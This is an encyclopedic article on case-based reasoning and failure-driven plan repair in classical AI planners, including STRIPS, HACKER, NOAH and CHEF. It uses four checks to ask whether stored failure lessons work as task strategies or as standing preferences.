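# Case-based reasoning and failure-driven plan repair in classical AI: did stored failure lessons stay strategies or become preferences?

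## What a stored failure lesson is, and when it would count as a preference

In case-based reasoning, an artificial intelligence program solves a new problem by finding a similar problem from its past and adapting what it did then. The method grew out of Roger Schank's work at Yale University on how one experience brings an earlier one to mind. Aamodt and Plaza's *Case-Based Reasoning* (1994) identifies CYRUS as the first case-based reasoner. Janet Kolodner, a member of Schank's group, wrote CYRUS to answer questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. By 1993, the field was large enough for about 120 people to attend a European workshop.

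Some of these programs made plans. When a plan failed, the program worked out why, changed the plan, and kept a record for the next time. The best known is CHEF, which Kristian Hammond built at Yale in the 1980s to invent Szechwan recipes. Related research on explanation-based learning produced programs that turned the explanation of a single failure into a general rule.

After many failures, such a program may have stored only advice about how to do a particular job in particular circumstances. But people who have had several bad experiences with a thing often come to dislike the thing itself, and the dislike then affects choices that have little to do with the original mishaps. The question here is whether anything similar built up in the programs. It has come up again with language-model agents, which use a large language model to carry out tasks over many steps. Some of them, such as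 Reflexion (2023), write notes in ordinary prose after a failed attempt and consult them on the next one. A note like "avoid that tool" could apply to one job or influence every later one.

### Goals, operators and plans

A planning program starts with a description of the current world and a *goal*, a condition that the program has to make true. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described an early and influential planner of this type, meant for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The planner represented both the world and its goal as logical statements. "Push a box to place b" became ∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)), which means that some object u is a box and is at b.

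An *operator* is the planner's description of one kind of action. It has a name with blanks to fill in, a list of preconditions, and a list of effects. For example, the operator goto(a, y) describes the robot moving from place a to place y. To apply it, the planner deletes the statement that the robot is at a, adds the statement that the robot is at y, and assumes everything else stays the same. A *plan* is a sequence of operators that leads from the starting model to one in which the goal holds.

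Nilsson and Fikes distinguished an operator from the routine it represents. The planner applies operators to a model while it is working out what to do, and the robot acts only when it runs the routines. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) gave the job of supervising execution to a separate program, PLANEX. A plan can therefore succeed in the model and still fail in the world, because its operators leave out an effect that matters.

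An *execution failure* occurs when a plan runs and either leaves a goal unmet or brings about a state the planner wanted to avoid. Hammond (1986), in *Case-based Planning*, distinguishes planning failures from expectation failures. Suppose someone goes out in the rain to fetch the newspaper and gets wet. This is a planning failure because he did not want to get wet, and an expectation failure because he did not expect to. A planning failure calls for a better plan, in this case one that includes an umbrella. An expectation failure calls for a change in the planner, because fixing the plan alone would not help it foresee the problem next time.

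### Cases, indexes and the four-step cycle

Most planners start afresh on each problem, searching for a combination of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. Cox, Muñoz-Avila and Bergmann (2006), in *Case-based planning*, contrast this with the case-based approach, in which the planner adapts an old plan. Hammond argues for the case-based approach partly because it saves effort, such as having to work out how to build a house from first principles a second time. He also argues that it helps with mistakes, because a plan that has already overcome a problem includes the solution.

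A *case* is a stored record of one past problem, what the program did about it and how that turned out. In *Case-Based Plan Adaptation*, Muñoz-Avila and Cox divide a case into the part the program adapts, usually the plan, and the part it uses to find the case again. The second part is the *index*, the set of features under which the program files the case. Choosing these features well is hard enough that Aamodt and Plaza call it "the indexing problem". In one of their examples, a physician remembers a patient from two weeks ago because the symptoms match. The memory is useful because the patients share symptoms rather than something irrelevant, such as hair colour.

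In Hammond's examples, a plan can be indexed by the goal it serves, the situation it suits and the problem it prevents. Asking the hotel desk for a wake-up call is a good plan for getting up on time, but a planner that indexes it only under that goal will try it at home. The plan for fetching the newspaper with an umbrella belongs under "fetch the newspaper", "it is raining" and the problem it prevents, "getting wet". With that last entry, a planner that predicts getting wet can look for plans that avoid it.

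Aamodt and Plaza describe case-based reasoning as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. The program first *retrieves* the case or cases most like the new problem. It then *reuses* the old solution, adapting it to the new situation. In Muñoz-Avila and Cox's example, a planner working out a trip from Cambridge, Massachusetts, to California keeps the flight to San Francisco from an old plan, replaces a taxi with the cheaper subway, adds a stop at a bank machine and drops the shuttle to San Jose. In the *revise* step, the solution is tested in the real world, by a teacher or in a simulation. If it fails, the program needs a *failure explanation*, which is a causal account of which steps and conditions produced the bad result. It then needs *plan repair*, a change to the failed plan that removes the cause, so that the program doesn't have to plan from scratch.

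In the last step, *retain*, the program selects which parts of the experience to keep, in what form, and under which index. Aamodt and Plaza write that after a failure, the program keeps the reason for it to avoid repeating the mistake. It can store the reason as a separate failure case or within the record of the whole problem. Many programs also adjust the index, strengthening the link between a feature and a case that helped and weakening the link to a case that did not. These adjustments last and make some cases easier to retrieve than others, but they don't change the program's goals.

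A stored failure lesson is whatever the system keeps from a failure during the retain step, including the index. The same remedy stored under two different indexes makes two different lessons, because the system will retrieve it on different occasions.

### Four checks on a stored lesson

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses "preference" to mean a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". This definition is broad enough to include much that nobody would call a liking. In the entry's example, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a room or build a shelter, so her preference may change with her purpose. Case-based reasoning also has its own thin use of the word. Aamodt and Plaza mention a system, the Massive Memory Architecture, with a "language of preferences" for choosing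 the best case from those it has retrieved.

The question about failure lessons depends on a narrower contrast, between task strategies and standing preferences, so neither use settles it. A *task strategy* is a lesson that changes how a program pursues a given goal and applies only when its conditions hold. A *standing preference* is a disposition to seek or avoid something across tasks, whatever the current task's goals. For example, wanting wood because the room is cold is a task strategy, while wanting to have wood around whether or not the room is cold is a standing preference.

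Four checks serve here to tell the two apart. They are this reference's own; neither Hammond nor Aamodt and Plaza proposed them.

The *trigger* is what must be true for the lesson to apply. A strategy applies only in particular circumstances, while a preference applies almost whenever the thing liked or disliked is present.

The *object* of a lesson is what it changes, which is either the means or the goals and their ranking. Hammond's planner ranks goals by value so that it can choose between old plans when each meets only some of the goals. Suppose the request is for a five-storey building of steel and glass, and the old plans are for a two-storey building of steel and glass and a five-storey building of brick. The planner should start from the first plan, because adding storeys is easier than changing the material throughout. The ranking in this example reflects how hard each goal is to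 add to an old plan. Hammond says that the source of the ranking does not matter, and he describes the ranking separately from the memory of failures. If failures did produce likes and dislikes in such a planner, this ranking is one place where they would appear.

*Duration* concerns whether the lesson's effect ends with the task, not how long the record stays in memory, since every stored lesson remains there after the task that produced it. A strategy can be stored for years and have no effect until its conditions recur.

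*Priority* is whether the lesson yields to the goals of the current task. If the task plainly requires what the lesson warns against, a planner that treats the lesson as a strategy will drop it or look for another route. If the lesson is a strong enough preference, the planner may follow it anyway and do worse at the task.

### The traveller who missed his ride

Hammond illustrates learning from failure with an air traveller who has arranged to share a ride to his hotel with a fellow traveller. He misses the ride because he has to wait for his checked luggage. According to Hammond, the feature that predicts this failure is "checking baggage while travelling with others", and the remedy is to bring only carry-on luggage the next time. No program ran the example, since CHEF handled cooking, not travel, but it is simple enough to test the checks on.

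Suppose the traveller could store the lesson in any of three forms. Hammond's is to carry his bags on when travelling with others. The other two are added here for contrast. One is a blanket rule never to check bags, and the other is a lasting dislike of checked bags that affects even which trips he takes.

| Check | "Carry on when travelling with others" | "Never check bags" | Lasting dislike of checked bags |
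|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A flight in company | Any flight | Any choice that involves checked bags, including the choice of trip |
| Object | Means: how he packs | Means: how he packs | Ends: avoiding checked bags matters to him in itself |
| Duration | Ends with the trip | Ends with the trip, starts again on the next flight | Continues between trips |
| Priority | Yields if the trip requires a checked bag | Depends on whether the rule allows exceptions | Competes with the purpose of the trip and may win |

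Hammond's version is a task strategy on all four checks, though the "object" check needs a qualification. When his planner predicts a problem, it adds the goal of avoiding that problem and searches for a plan that meets this goal along with the others. But the added goal serves one the traveller already had, getting to the hotel with his companion, and doesn't apply when he flies alone. If he must bring a display stand that will not fit in the cabin, he can check it and ask his companion to hold the car.

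Even this version has a trigger slightly broader than the facts support. If the companion has also checked a bag, both will be waiting at the same carousel, so the traveler won't miss a ride. A fuller explanation of the failure would have identified the real condition, that someone with a car is ready to leave before the luggage arrives. Hammond makes the general point that a planner can assign blame more exactly when it has a richer vocabulary for describing the causes of a failure.

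It is just as easy to classify the lasting dislike as a preference. Given a choice between two otherwise equally good holidays, the traveller picks the one that doesn't need a suitcase in the hold, even when the choice has no effect on getting a ride to a hotel.

The blanket rule is the hard case. It is what remains of Hammond's lesson when the condition is lost, which can happen simply because the planner didn't record why the failure occurred. If it stored only "checked a bag, missed the ride", it would have no grounds for mentioning the companion in its rule. The man's values haven't changed, yet he now behaves just as a man who hates checked bags would, bringing a carry-on even when he flies alone, when nobody is waiting for him, and when a suitcase would be more convenient.

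An observer at the airport who sees only a traveler's choices cannot tell the two apart. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice alone, without reference to mental states. By that definition, both men prefer carry-on luggage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, economists have mostly not followed him, and his definition would not suit the present question because it would count every over-general rule as a preference.

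Watching which trips he takes only partly helps to tell the rule from the dislike, because the rule, though it is about packing, can also affect which trips he takes. Suppose the traveller works out a plan for each trip before choosing between them. Under a strict rule against checked bags, the skiing holiday has no workable plan, so he goes to the beach instead. A restriction on means has then settled a choice between ends, although he has nothing against skiing or suitcases.

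The two men still differ in what would change their minds. The blanket rule rests on the mistaken belief that checked bags lead to missed rides whether or not anyone is waiting. Someone could show the traveller that this is false, and if he still had the reason on record, he could put the missing condition back. News about luggage carousels would not refute a dislike, because preferences, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, concern matters of value and not of fact. But a rule stored without its reason may resist correction too, because nothing remains to check it against.

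A wide trigger is therefore weak evidence of a preference, since careless indexing can produce one by accident. Object and priority are stronger evidence, and a researcher can check both in a program like CHEF by reading the stored entry to see whether it concerns a step in a plan or the ranking of goals, and by seeing what the program does when the entry conflicts with the task.

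## Early programs that learned from their own bugs, 1973 to 1985

STRIPS stored successful plans before planners began storing their failures. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, by Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, described an addition to STRIPS that replaced the specific objects in a finished plan with blanks, so a plan for pushing one box through one door could be reused for other boxes and doors. STRIPS kept the generalized plan in a *triangle table*, a grid showing which steps supply the conditions that later steps need. On a new problem, it could use all or part of the plan as a single operator.

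The robot could still run into trouble when it carried out a plan. The execution program, PLANEX, skipped steps that the task did not need and repeated steps that had not worked (Fikes, *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, 1971). But neither STRIPS nor PLANEX stored what had gone wrong, so if a box jammed in a doorway, the robot would start with the same plan the next time.

### How HACKER debugged its own programs

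Gerald Sussman wrote HACKER at MIT in the early 1970s. When the program failed on one problem, it changed how it handled the next. Sussman (1973) used it in *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* to study how someone acquires a skill, by which he meant the ability to solve problems efficiently in one domain. HACKER's domain was the *blocks world*, a simulated table with toy blocks and a hand that lifts one block at a time. The hand cannot lift a block with another on top of it, and it can put a block down only where there is room.

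HACKER's plans were short computer programs, so repairing a plan meant debugging a program. Sussman, in a *Progress Report* from about January 1973, observed that programmers hardly ever start from nothing and usually patch a program that almost does the job. HACKER therefore kept an "Answer Library" of procedures, each filed under the type of problem it solves. Cohen (1982), in *Planning and Problem Solving*, lists its other stores: facts about blocks, techniques for writing programs, and known types of bug with suitable patches. Given a problem, HACKER looked for a procedure that fitted it and wrote a new one if it found none.

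When HACKER wrote a program with several subgoals, it relied on what Sussman called the *linear assumption*, that subgoals are independent and can be achieved in any order. The assumption is often false. In Cohen's example, someone who has to paint a ladder and a ceiling should paint the ceiling first, because nobody can stand on a freshly painted ladder. But ten subgoals have more than three million possible orders, far too many to check them all. HACKER picked one order, tried it and fixed whatever went wrong.

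The simplest bug was a missing prerequisite. Suppose the task is to put block A on block B, and block C is sitting on A. HACKER's procedure is to move A with the hand, and the move fails. As Cohen describes it, the program diagnoses such a failure by consulting its library of bug types and classifying the fault as PREREQUISITE-MISSING, meaning that a step needs a condition that no earlier step brings about. It then searches its facts about blocks and finds that a block must have a clear top before the hand can move it. The patch adds an instruction to clear the block before moving it.

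In Sussman's report, HACKER adds the patch to its general procedure for putting any block on any other. To carry out the patch, it also has to write a routine for clearing a block. Although HACKER writes this routine in response to a single failure with three blocks, the routine works unchanged for piles of any height.

A second type of bug comes from the linear assumption itself. To catch it, HACKER monitored each new program as it ran. When the program achieved a subgoal, HACKER marked the subgoal as *protected*, and any attempt to undo it before the whole job was finished stopped the run with an error.

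Sussman's example is a tower with A on B and B on C. All three blocks start on the table, and HACKER's first program takes the two subgoals in the order they appear in the request.

| Step | Blocks afterwards | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| First program: put A on B | A on B; C alone | "A on B" becomes protected |
| First program: put B on C | No change | The hand needs B clear, but moving A would undo "A on B", so the run stops |
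| Patched program: put B on C | B on C; A alone | "B on C" becomes protected |
| Patched program: put A on B | A on B on C | The tower is complete |

Before patching the program, HACKER searches back through its unfinished goals for an alternative and finds none. B cannot move while A is on top of it, and wherever the hand puts A down, A will no longer be on B. The fault must therefore lie in the order of the two subgoals, so HACKER swaps them. Sussman called this bug PREREQUISITE-CLOBBERS-BROTHER-GOAL. The "brother" is the other subgoal, which the program undoes while meeting a prerequisite of the current one.

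In the progress report, Sussman says that he had not yet coded this debugging knowledge, so the example shows how he meant HACKER to reason. The version of HACKER that he presented that August also kept the lesson as a *critic*, a stored rule that checks new programs for a known fault before they run. For the tower bug, the critic looks for any program that puts one block on a second before putting the second on a third, and reverses the two steps. The critic doesn't name blocks A, B and C, since the bug would have occurred with any three blocks. In Cohen's account of a later tower problem, HACKER builds from the ground up because of its previous experience, without failing first.

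### The Sussman anomaly

Building from the ground up is good advice but isn't always enough. Suppose C starts on A, with B beside them on the table, and the goal is again to have A on B and B on C. Sussman discussed this problem in a chapter on "Anomalous Situations", and planning researchers now call it the *Sussman anomaly*.

Following its earlier lesson, HACKER starts with "B on C", which makes a pile of three blocks with A at the bottom. To get A out, it has to take B off C again, and that undoes a protected subgoal. HACKER then tries the opposite order. It moves C to the table and puts A on B, but now it can't put B on C without taking A off, which also breaks a protection.

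Cohen reports that HACKER can only produce a clumsy plan, which lets the violation happen and then achieves the lost subgoal again. The hand puts B on C, takes B off, takes C off A, puts B back on C and finally puts A on B. This takes five moves, but three would be enough if the hand moved C to the table, B onto C and then A onto B.

The best plan alternates between the two goals. It first clears A so that A can later go on B, then puts B on C, and finally puts A on B. HACKER could swap the two goals as wholes, but it could not move a step from one ahead of the other. The lesson it had learned was correct, since the best plan also puts B on C before it puts A on B. But the lesson covered only the order of the goals, and the fault lay among the steps that prepare for each goal. More experience of the same kind would not have helped, because neither order was right when each goal was handled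 as a whole.

Two later planners could find the three-move plan. INTERPLAN, which Austin Tate developed at the University of Edinburgh in 1974, first tries the same swaps as HACKER. When those fail, it promotes the troublesome subgoal, here clearing A, ahead of both main goals. Richard Waldinger's planner (1977) starts with a plan for one goal and then looks for a place to insert the other. It first makes a plan to clear A and put A on B. Adding "put B on C" at the end would disturb A, so the planner moves that step earlier until it no longer interferes, which places it between the two existing steps. This avoids the repeated work that HACKER and INTERPLAN do after each reordering. But Cohen points out that the planner has nothing to guide its search for the right place and may leave redundant steps in the plan.

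Earl Sacerdoti, at the Stanford Research Institute, instead proposed leaving the steps of a plan unordered until there is a reason to put one before another (*The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, 1975). His planner, NOAH, expands each goal into more detailed steps, and after each expansion a set of critics inspects the result. Three of these critics, according to the programming blog My Secret Life as a Spaghetti Coder, are "Resolve Conflicts", "Use Existing Objects" and "Eliminate Redundant Preconditions".

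The first of these is enough to solve the anomaly. The hand can move a block only when nothing is on top of it. Putting A on B would cover B, so B has to go on C first. Putting B on C would cover C, so C has to come off A before that. The resulting three-move plan clears A, puts B on C, and then puts A on B.

NOAH's critics do much the same job as HACKER's, but Sacerdoti wrote them in advance from his own knowledge of how plans go wrong. NOAH doesn't add to them when a plan fails, so only HACKER's critics are failure lessons in the sense used here.

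### A HACKER critic and the four checks

A HACKER critic is permanent and inspects every new program, whatever the task, so at first it can seem like a standing preference.

The critic checks every program but acts only on those that put one block on a second and then the second on a third. It does not act on a program that clears a table, for example. The rule stays in memory permanently but has no effect between programs.

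The critic changes the order of instructions in a program whose goal has already been set, so that the code will work. It can't make HACKER more or less inclined to build towers, because HACKER gets its tasks from a person and never chooses between them.

The anomaly partly tests priority. HACKER treats every violation of a protected subgoal as a bug, but when both orders of the subgoals produce a violation, it accepts the bug and completes the task. This directly shows only that the task overrides the protection rule, which is separate from the critic. Still, the critic exists only to prevent such violations, so it would be odd if it outranked the goals that override protection. A HACKER critic is a task strategy on all four checks.

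Another example in Sussman's progress report is closer to a general disposition. The task is to put both A and B on top of C. By default, the hand puts A in the middle of C, where it is most stable, but this leaves no room for B. HACKER can attribute a lack of space to either clutter or bad arrangement. Removing clutter won't help because the only object in the way is A, which is protected. HACKER therefore treats the arrangement as the cause, and the hand pushes A to the edge, which makes room for B.

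After completing the task, HACKER checks the run for any block that moved twice with nothing else moving in between, on the principle that the hand should have put it in the right place the first time. It then edits the program so that A goes straight to the edge. This looks rather like a preference for tidy work, because HACKER runs the check whatever the task is, and here it revises a program that has just succeeded.

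Sussman had a practical reason for making HACKER avoid double moves, however. If the task had also called for a block on top of A, pushing A aside would have meant pushing a small tower. This was the most general disposition in HACKER, and Sussman built it in rather than having the program learn it from experience. The lesson HACKER did learn from failure was much more specific.

### Schank's remindings

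A HACKER critic applies only to programs that stack blocks. Schank's *Dynamic Memory* (1982) deals with everyday experience, where a lesson from one part of life may be useful in quite another. His earlier work with the psychologist Robert Abelson had used *scripts*, stored outlines of routine events, such as eating in a restaurant, that tell a person or a program what to expect next. *Dynamic Memory* examines how such structures change with experience.

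In Schank's account, memory stores an unexpected episode at the point where the expectation failed. A restaurant meal that goes as expected contains little worth storing separately. In one of his examples, a seafood restaurant makes its customers pay before the food arrives. A diner who expected to pay at the end stores the visit under that expectation. If another restaurant later asks him to pay first, the same expectation fails again and he remembers the earlier visit. Schank called this *reminding*. The diner can then work out what the two visits have in common and adjust his expectations.

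Schank also divided routines into scenes that several routines share. Taking a flight and eating at a restaurant both involve a scene for paying, so someone paying for a flight could remember a surprise that happened while paying at a restaurant.

Some remindings connect events that are less alike. In another of Schank's examples, a man complains that his wife never cooks his steak as rare as he likes it. This reminds his listener of a barber in England who, thirty years earlier, would not cut his hair as short as he wanted. The episodes share an explanation, that someone performing a service did not go as far as the customer asked, perhaps because the request seemed too extreme. Filing the memories under "steak" or "haircut" could not have connected them.

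To hold such memories, Schank proposed *thematic organization packets*, or TOPs. A TOP represents an abstract relation between goals and circumstances, independent of subject matter. On his account, *West Side Story* reminds people of *Romeo and Juliet* because in both, two people pursue a shared goal against outside opposition. More specific features, such as a false report of a death, help pick out one story from the others stored under the same TOP. A lesson stored there, such as to confirm bad news before acting on it, would apply to business partners as well as lovers. Schank used TOPs mainly to explain understanding and reminding, and Hammond later used them in CHEF to find repairs for failed plans.

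Schank's evidence was largely remindings that he and his colleagues had noticed in themselves. These examples make it plausible that people store some experiences under an explanation, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. People remember the striking cases, and when they explain a reminding afterwards, they can usually find something the two episodes share.

If Schank is right, a reminding has a much wider trigger than a HACKER critic, since a conversation about dinner can remind someone of a haircut that went wrong. It concerns an expectation, though its wide trigger alone would make it look more like a preference. A diner who has learned that some restaurants ask for payment first has changed his mind about what will happen, and he may not care when he pays. The revised expectation can last for years, and he may use it to choose a strategy, such as checking his wallet before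 he orders, but it doesn't compete with his wish to eat there.

He might also come to dislike restaurants of that kind and avoid them even when he had plenty of money. Reminding could help sustain that dislike by bringing back the earlier visit each time, but it would not produce it. An episode stored under a failed expectation records only that things turned out differently from what he expected, and he would store a pleasant surprise in the same way.

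## How CHEF explains a failed plan and repairs it, 1986

Hammond turned Schank's TOPs into a store of repair instructions for CHEF. Each TOP describes one way the steps of a plan can interfere with each other, such as a step that spoils the conditions another step needs, and lists a few general ways to fix it. To find the right TOP, CHEF first needs an explanation of what went wrong, which it gets from a simulated kitchen.

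### A first attempt at beef and broccoli

CHEF starts with ten recipes and made twenty-one more from them in the runs Hammond reports. A user asks for a dish by naming its type and what should be in it. One request was for a stir-fried dish with beef and broccoli.

Several modules handle the request in turn. The ANTICIPATOR checks whether this combination of goals has caused trouble before, and on a first attempt it finds nothing. The RETRIEVER then looks for the single old recipe that meets as many of the goals as possible, and returns beef and green beans. That recipe is a stir-fry with beef, and it partly meets the third goal because green beans and broccoli are both vegetables.

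The MODIFIER then replaces the beans with broccoli. It also applies CHEF's *ingredient critics*, small rules for handling particular foods. One of them adds a step to chop the broccoli. In the new recipe, the cook stir-fries half a pound of beef with the seasonings for one minute, adds half a pound of broccoli, and stir-fries everything for three more minutes.

The user didn't say how the dish should turn out, so CHEF works this out from its general description of a stir-fry and from the ingredients. The beef should be tender, the broccoli crisp, and the dish savoury, salty and sweet, with a taste of garlic. CHEF will check the recipe largely against these standards, which Hammond supplied.

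The MODIFIER does no causal reasoning. It makes as few changes as it can, on the assumption that a recipe that worked before will probably keep working if most of it stays the same. If a substitution breaks something, CHEF detects the problem only when it runs the recipe.

### The simulated kitchen

CHEF runs each recipe through a simulator instead of cooking real food, and Hammond treats the simulator as the program's equivalent of the real world. Before each step, the simulator uses one set of rules to check whether the step's requirements are met. If they are, it uses a second set to work out the results and records the new taste, texture and size of each ingredient in a table.

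Two of the result rules account for the soggy broccoli. Under the first, meat stir-fried for more than two minutes gives off liquid in proportion to its weight. Under the second, a crisp vegetable stir-fried for more than two minutes in a pan containing liquid goes soggy. The beef's first minute alone in the pan is too short to trigger the first rule, but the next three minutes trigger both.

When the run ends, CHEF compares the table with its goals. It can recognise three kinds of failure. A recipe may stop partway because a step is impossible, or finish without meeting one of its goals. It may also meet every goal but produce a result on CHEF's list of things to always avoid, such as the taste of iodine in its first stir-fried fish. The broccoli fails in two ways, because it misses the goal of being crisp and it is soggy, which CHEF classes as a bad texture.

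### Seven questions about soggy broccoli

As it runs, the simulator records which step produced each state and which conditions made that result possible. CHEF follows these links to explain the failure, guided by seven fixed questions.

| Question | Answer for the beef and broccoli |
|---|---|
| What is the failure? | The broccoli is not crisp |
| What is the preferred state? | The broccoli is crisp |
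| What was the plan to achieve it? | Stir-fry the broccoli, beef and seasonings together for three minutes |
| What conditions led to the failure? | 4.8 teaspoons of thin liquid in the pan, from the beef |
| What caused those conditions? | The same three minutes of stir-frying |
| Do the conditions satisfy any goals? | No, the liquid is only a side effect |
| What goals does the step that caused them serve? | A savoury dish and tender beef |

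The first five answers identify the failure and its source, and the last two identify what a repair must preserve. Stir-frying makes the beef tender, so CHEF can't drop that step, but nothing in the dish depends on the liquid.

Hammond describes the answers with a few causal terms. A *desired effect* is a result of a step that either meets one of the planner's goals or enables a later step that meets one. A *side effect* is a result that does neither. A side effect that appears while the step is still running, as the liquid does, is a *developing side effect*, and CHEF may be able to deal with it by doing something else at the same time.

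The vocabulary also has three kinds of precondition. A *required precondition* must hold for the step to run at all. For example, shrimp fresh from a marinade are too slippery to shell, so the simulator stops at that step. A *satisfaction condition* must hold when a step begins for the step to have its intended result. A soufflé with too much liquid will bake but won't rise. A *maintenance condition* must hold throughout the step. The pan has to stay dry while the broccoli cooks, and the beef violates this condition.

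### From the explanation to a repair

The explanation, now in general form, is that a step's side effect has violated a condition the same step needs while it is running. CHEF uses these features to select the TOP named SIDE-EFFECT:DISABLED-CONDITION:CONCURRENT. Hammond says there are twenty TOPs when he introduces this run, but counts sixteen when he describes them one by one.

If an earlier step had released the liquid, CHEF would have reached a different TOP, whose strategies include reordering the steps. Reordering cannot help here because there is only one step to move.

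In the run, the TOP provides three strategies. Each is a general description with blanks, which CHEF fills in from its answers. CHEF then checks whether it can carry out each completed strategy, in two cases by searching a library of cooking steps.

| Strategy | Question for this recipe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Split and reform | Can CHEF divide the stir-frying into separate steps and combine the results? | Yes |
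| Alter the plan to avoid the side effect | Is there another way to make the dish savoury that leaves no liquid in the pan? | None found |
| Add an adjunct plan | Can another step, run at the same time, get rid of the liquid? | None found |

Hammond later described this TOP as having five strategies. He divided the adjunct plan into two versions, one that removes the liquid and one that protects the broccoli from it, and added the option of replacing the step that needs a dry pan.

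Any of these would save the broccoli if CHEF had a way to do it. The adjunct plan fails because the library contains nothing that soaks up liquid from a hot pan. Hammond suggests that a sponge would do the job, but CHEF has no sponge. That leaves "split and reform", which replaces the three minutes of joint cooking with five steps:

1. Stir-fry the broccoli for three minutes.
2. Take it out of the pan.
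3. Stir-fry the beef and seasonings for three minutes.
4. Add the broccoli to the beef.
5. Stir-fry everything together for half a minute.

The beef still gives off liquid and the broccoli still ends up in it, but the broccoli now spends only half a minute there, well short of the two minutes the simulator's rule requires. CHEF simulates a repaired recipe again to check that the change worked, then stores the recipe with links that will let CHEF predict the problem next time.

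Sometimes several repairs are possible. When CHEF turns a vanilla soufflé into a strawberry one, the pulped fruit adds 2.4 teaspoons of liquid, which upsets the balance with the whipped egg, and the soufflé falls. Five strategies produce four workable changes: use strawberry preserves instead, mix in more flour, drain the fruit or add more egg white. CHEF chooses among them with rules of thumb, such as "It is better to add more than to replace", and adds egg white. Hammond likes this repair because it changes the recipe least and so is least likely to cause another problem.

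### When the same liquid is wanted

If the user had also asked for a sauce made from the beef's juices (a request invented here), the pan would still hold 4.8 teaspoons of liquid and the broccoli would be just as soggy, but the answer to the sixth question would change. CHEF would then choose DESIRED-EFFECT:DISABLED-CONDITION:CONCURRENT, the TOP Hammond says it would use if the liquid served a goal.

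That TOP still allows CHEF to split the cooking, to find a step that doesn't need a dry pan, or to protect the broccoli while leaving the liquid in place. It doesn't include removing the liquid or cooking the beef in a way that produces none, because either would leave the user without the sauce. Hammond points out that the description of a problem can change with the planner's goals even when the causes stay the same.

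In this diagnosis, CHEF counts the liquid as a problem only because it interferes with something the current dish needs, and it would protect the same liquid if another dish needed it. A person who had ruined enough dinners might instead develop a preference, disliking any liquid in a frying pan. CHEF's repair changes the means and yields to the goals of the task, so it counts as a strategy by the checks for object and priority.

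CHEF's list of tastes and textures to avoid is closer to a set of dislikes. CHEF checks every finished dish against this list, whatever the user asked for. The list concerns the outcome itself and stays in force from one task to the next. But CHEF does not learn the list from experience. When a fish dish fails, CHEF learns that its recipe produces the taste of iodine, which it already classes as bad.

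Hammond's examples cannot show whether these aversions would outrank a user's request. He left out the TOP for an effect that both meets a goal and is bad in itself, because CHEF never encountered one. A parent's request for soft broccoli for a toddler would have been such a case.

### Is it better to explain or to start again?

Hammond argues that a causal explanation lets a planner repair the cause of a failure, whereas weaker methods backtrack and try something else or discard the plan and start again. His best argument concerns PANDORA, a planner that Robert Wilensky developed around 1980. When PANDORA plans to fetch a newspaper in the rain, its simulator predicts that the planner will get wet. PANDORA then looks for a plan stored under the goal of staying dry and finds one that uses a raincoat.

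Hammond asks what would happen if PANDORA had to go into a flooded basement. It would again predict getting wet, look under the same goal and put on the raincoat, which only helps with one possible cause of getting wet. PANDORA has a description of what will go wrong but not why, so it can't distinguish failures that have the same result but may need different repairs. Hammond didn't run this example on PANDORA, but his argument is sound if his account of the program is right.

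Hammond's comparison with HACKER is less one-sided. CHEF's vocabulary distinguishes obstacles that are among the planner's goals from those that aren't, so CHEF can suggest four ways of dealing with a freshly painted ladder: paint the ceiling first, dry the ladder, paint it in a way that doesn't leave it wet, or reach the ceiling without it. HACKER's standard repair was to reorder the steps. But in the three-block tower, the obstacle is one of the goals, and CHEF's approach adds only the suggestion to find a way to move a block with another on top of it. Hammond admits that this is "not a particularly exciting gain".

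These comparisons show that CHEF could describe more kinds of problems and suggest more repairs, but not that it would reach a good recipe sooner than a program that made changes blindly. Hammond's summary of CHEF's advantages gives no running times or counts of failed attempts.

The broccoli example is a weak test of the claim. CHEF has seventeen repair strategies, and the failed recipe has eight steps. A program with no explanation could try each strategy on each step, 136 combinations in all, and simulate the results until the broccoli came out crisp. That would be clumsy, but simulated attempts use few resources. An explanation matters much more when each attempt uses up real food, or when the planner is a surgeon, as in some of Hammond's illustrations.

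Hammond (1987) writes in *Explaining and Repairing Plans That Fail* that a program can use detailed descriptions of a failure's causes to decide between repairs. The soufflé example supports a slightly weaker claim. The explanation reduced seventeen strategies to five, and the library reduced those to four workable changes, but CHEF used its rules of thumb to make the final choice. CHEF could work out every change before choosing because it looked up the steps in a table. Hammond says in his thesis that this would be too much work for a more ambitious program.

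A dish of fish with peanuts is a better example of why explanation is useful. CHEF has already learned to marinate stir-fried fish in rice wine to hide the taste of iodine. The peanuts need salt, which brings back the iodine taste, so CHEF adds more wine. The extra liquid ruins the texture of the fish.

A program that detected only that the fish was wet might remove the wine, and it would discover its mistake only after another run, when the iodine taste returned. CHEF's explanation includes the wine's purpose, which is to hide that taste, so CHEF searches for another step that would hide it without adding liquid. It ends up using crushed ginger in place of at least some of the wine.

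Hammond says that any strategy under the right TOP will repair the problem if the planner can carry it out, but the same dish shows that a repair can cause a new problem. The extra wine fixed the taste and caused the next problem, which CHEF found by simulating the recipe again.

### What the simulator leaves untested

CHEF explains failures with the same rules that run its simulator, so, as Hammond writes, it "can always explain the failures it encounters". This is less impressive than it sounds, because the explanation only repeats the rules the simulator used to produce the failure. For soggy broccoli, those are a rule about meat and a rule about vegetables.

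It also complicates the idea that CHEF learns about the world from its failures. Hammond treats a failed plan as evidence that the planner's knowledge was faulty, but both rules were in the program before it attempted the dish, and the MODIFIER didn't consult them. *CHEF* (Hammond, 1986) describes a case-based planner as relying on its memories "instead of a base of rules". That fairly describes how CHEF finds a starting recipe, but its repairs depend on a base of rules throughout.

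Working out the consequences of every plan in advance takes a lot of computation, so Hammond had CHEF consult the rules and build an explanation only after a plan fails. The difference between foresight and experience is still small in this program. A simulation counts as experience because Hammond says it stands for the real world, and he notes that the same technique can repair plans found to be faulty before anyone runs them.

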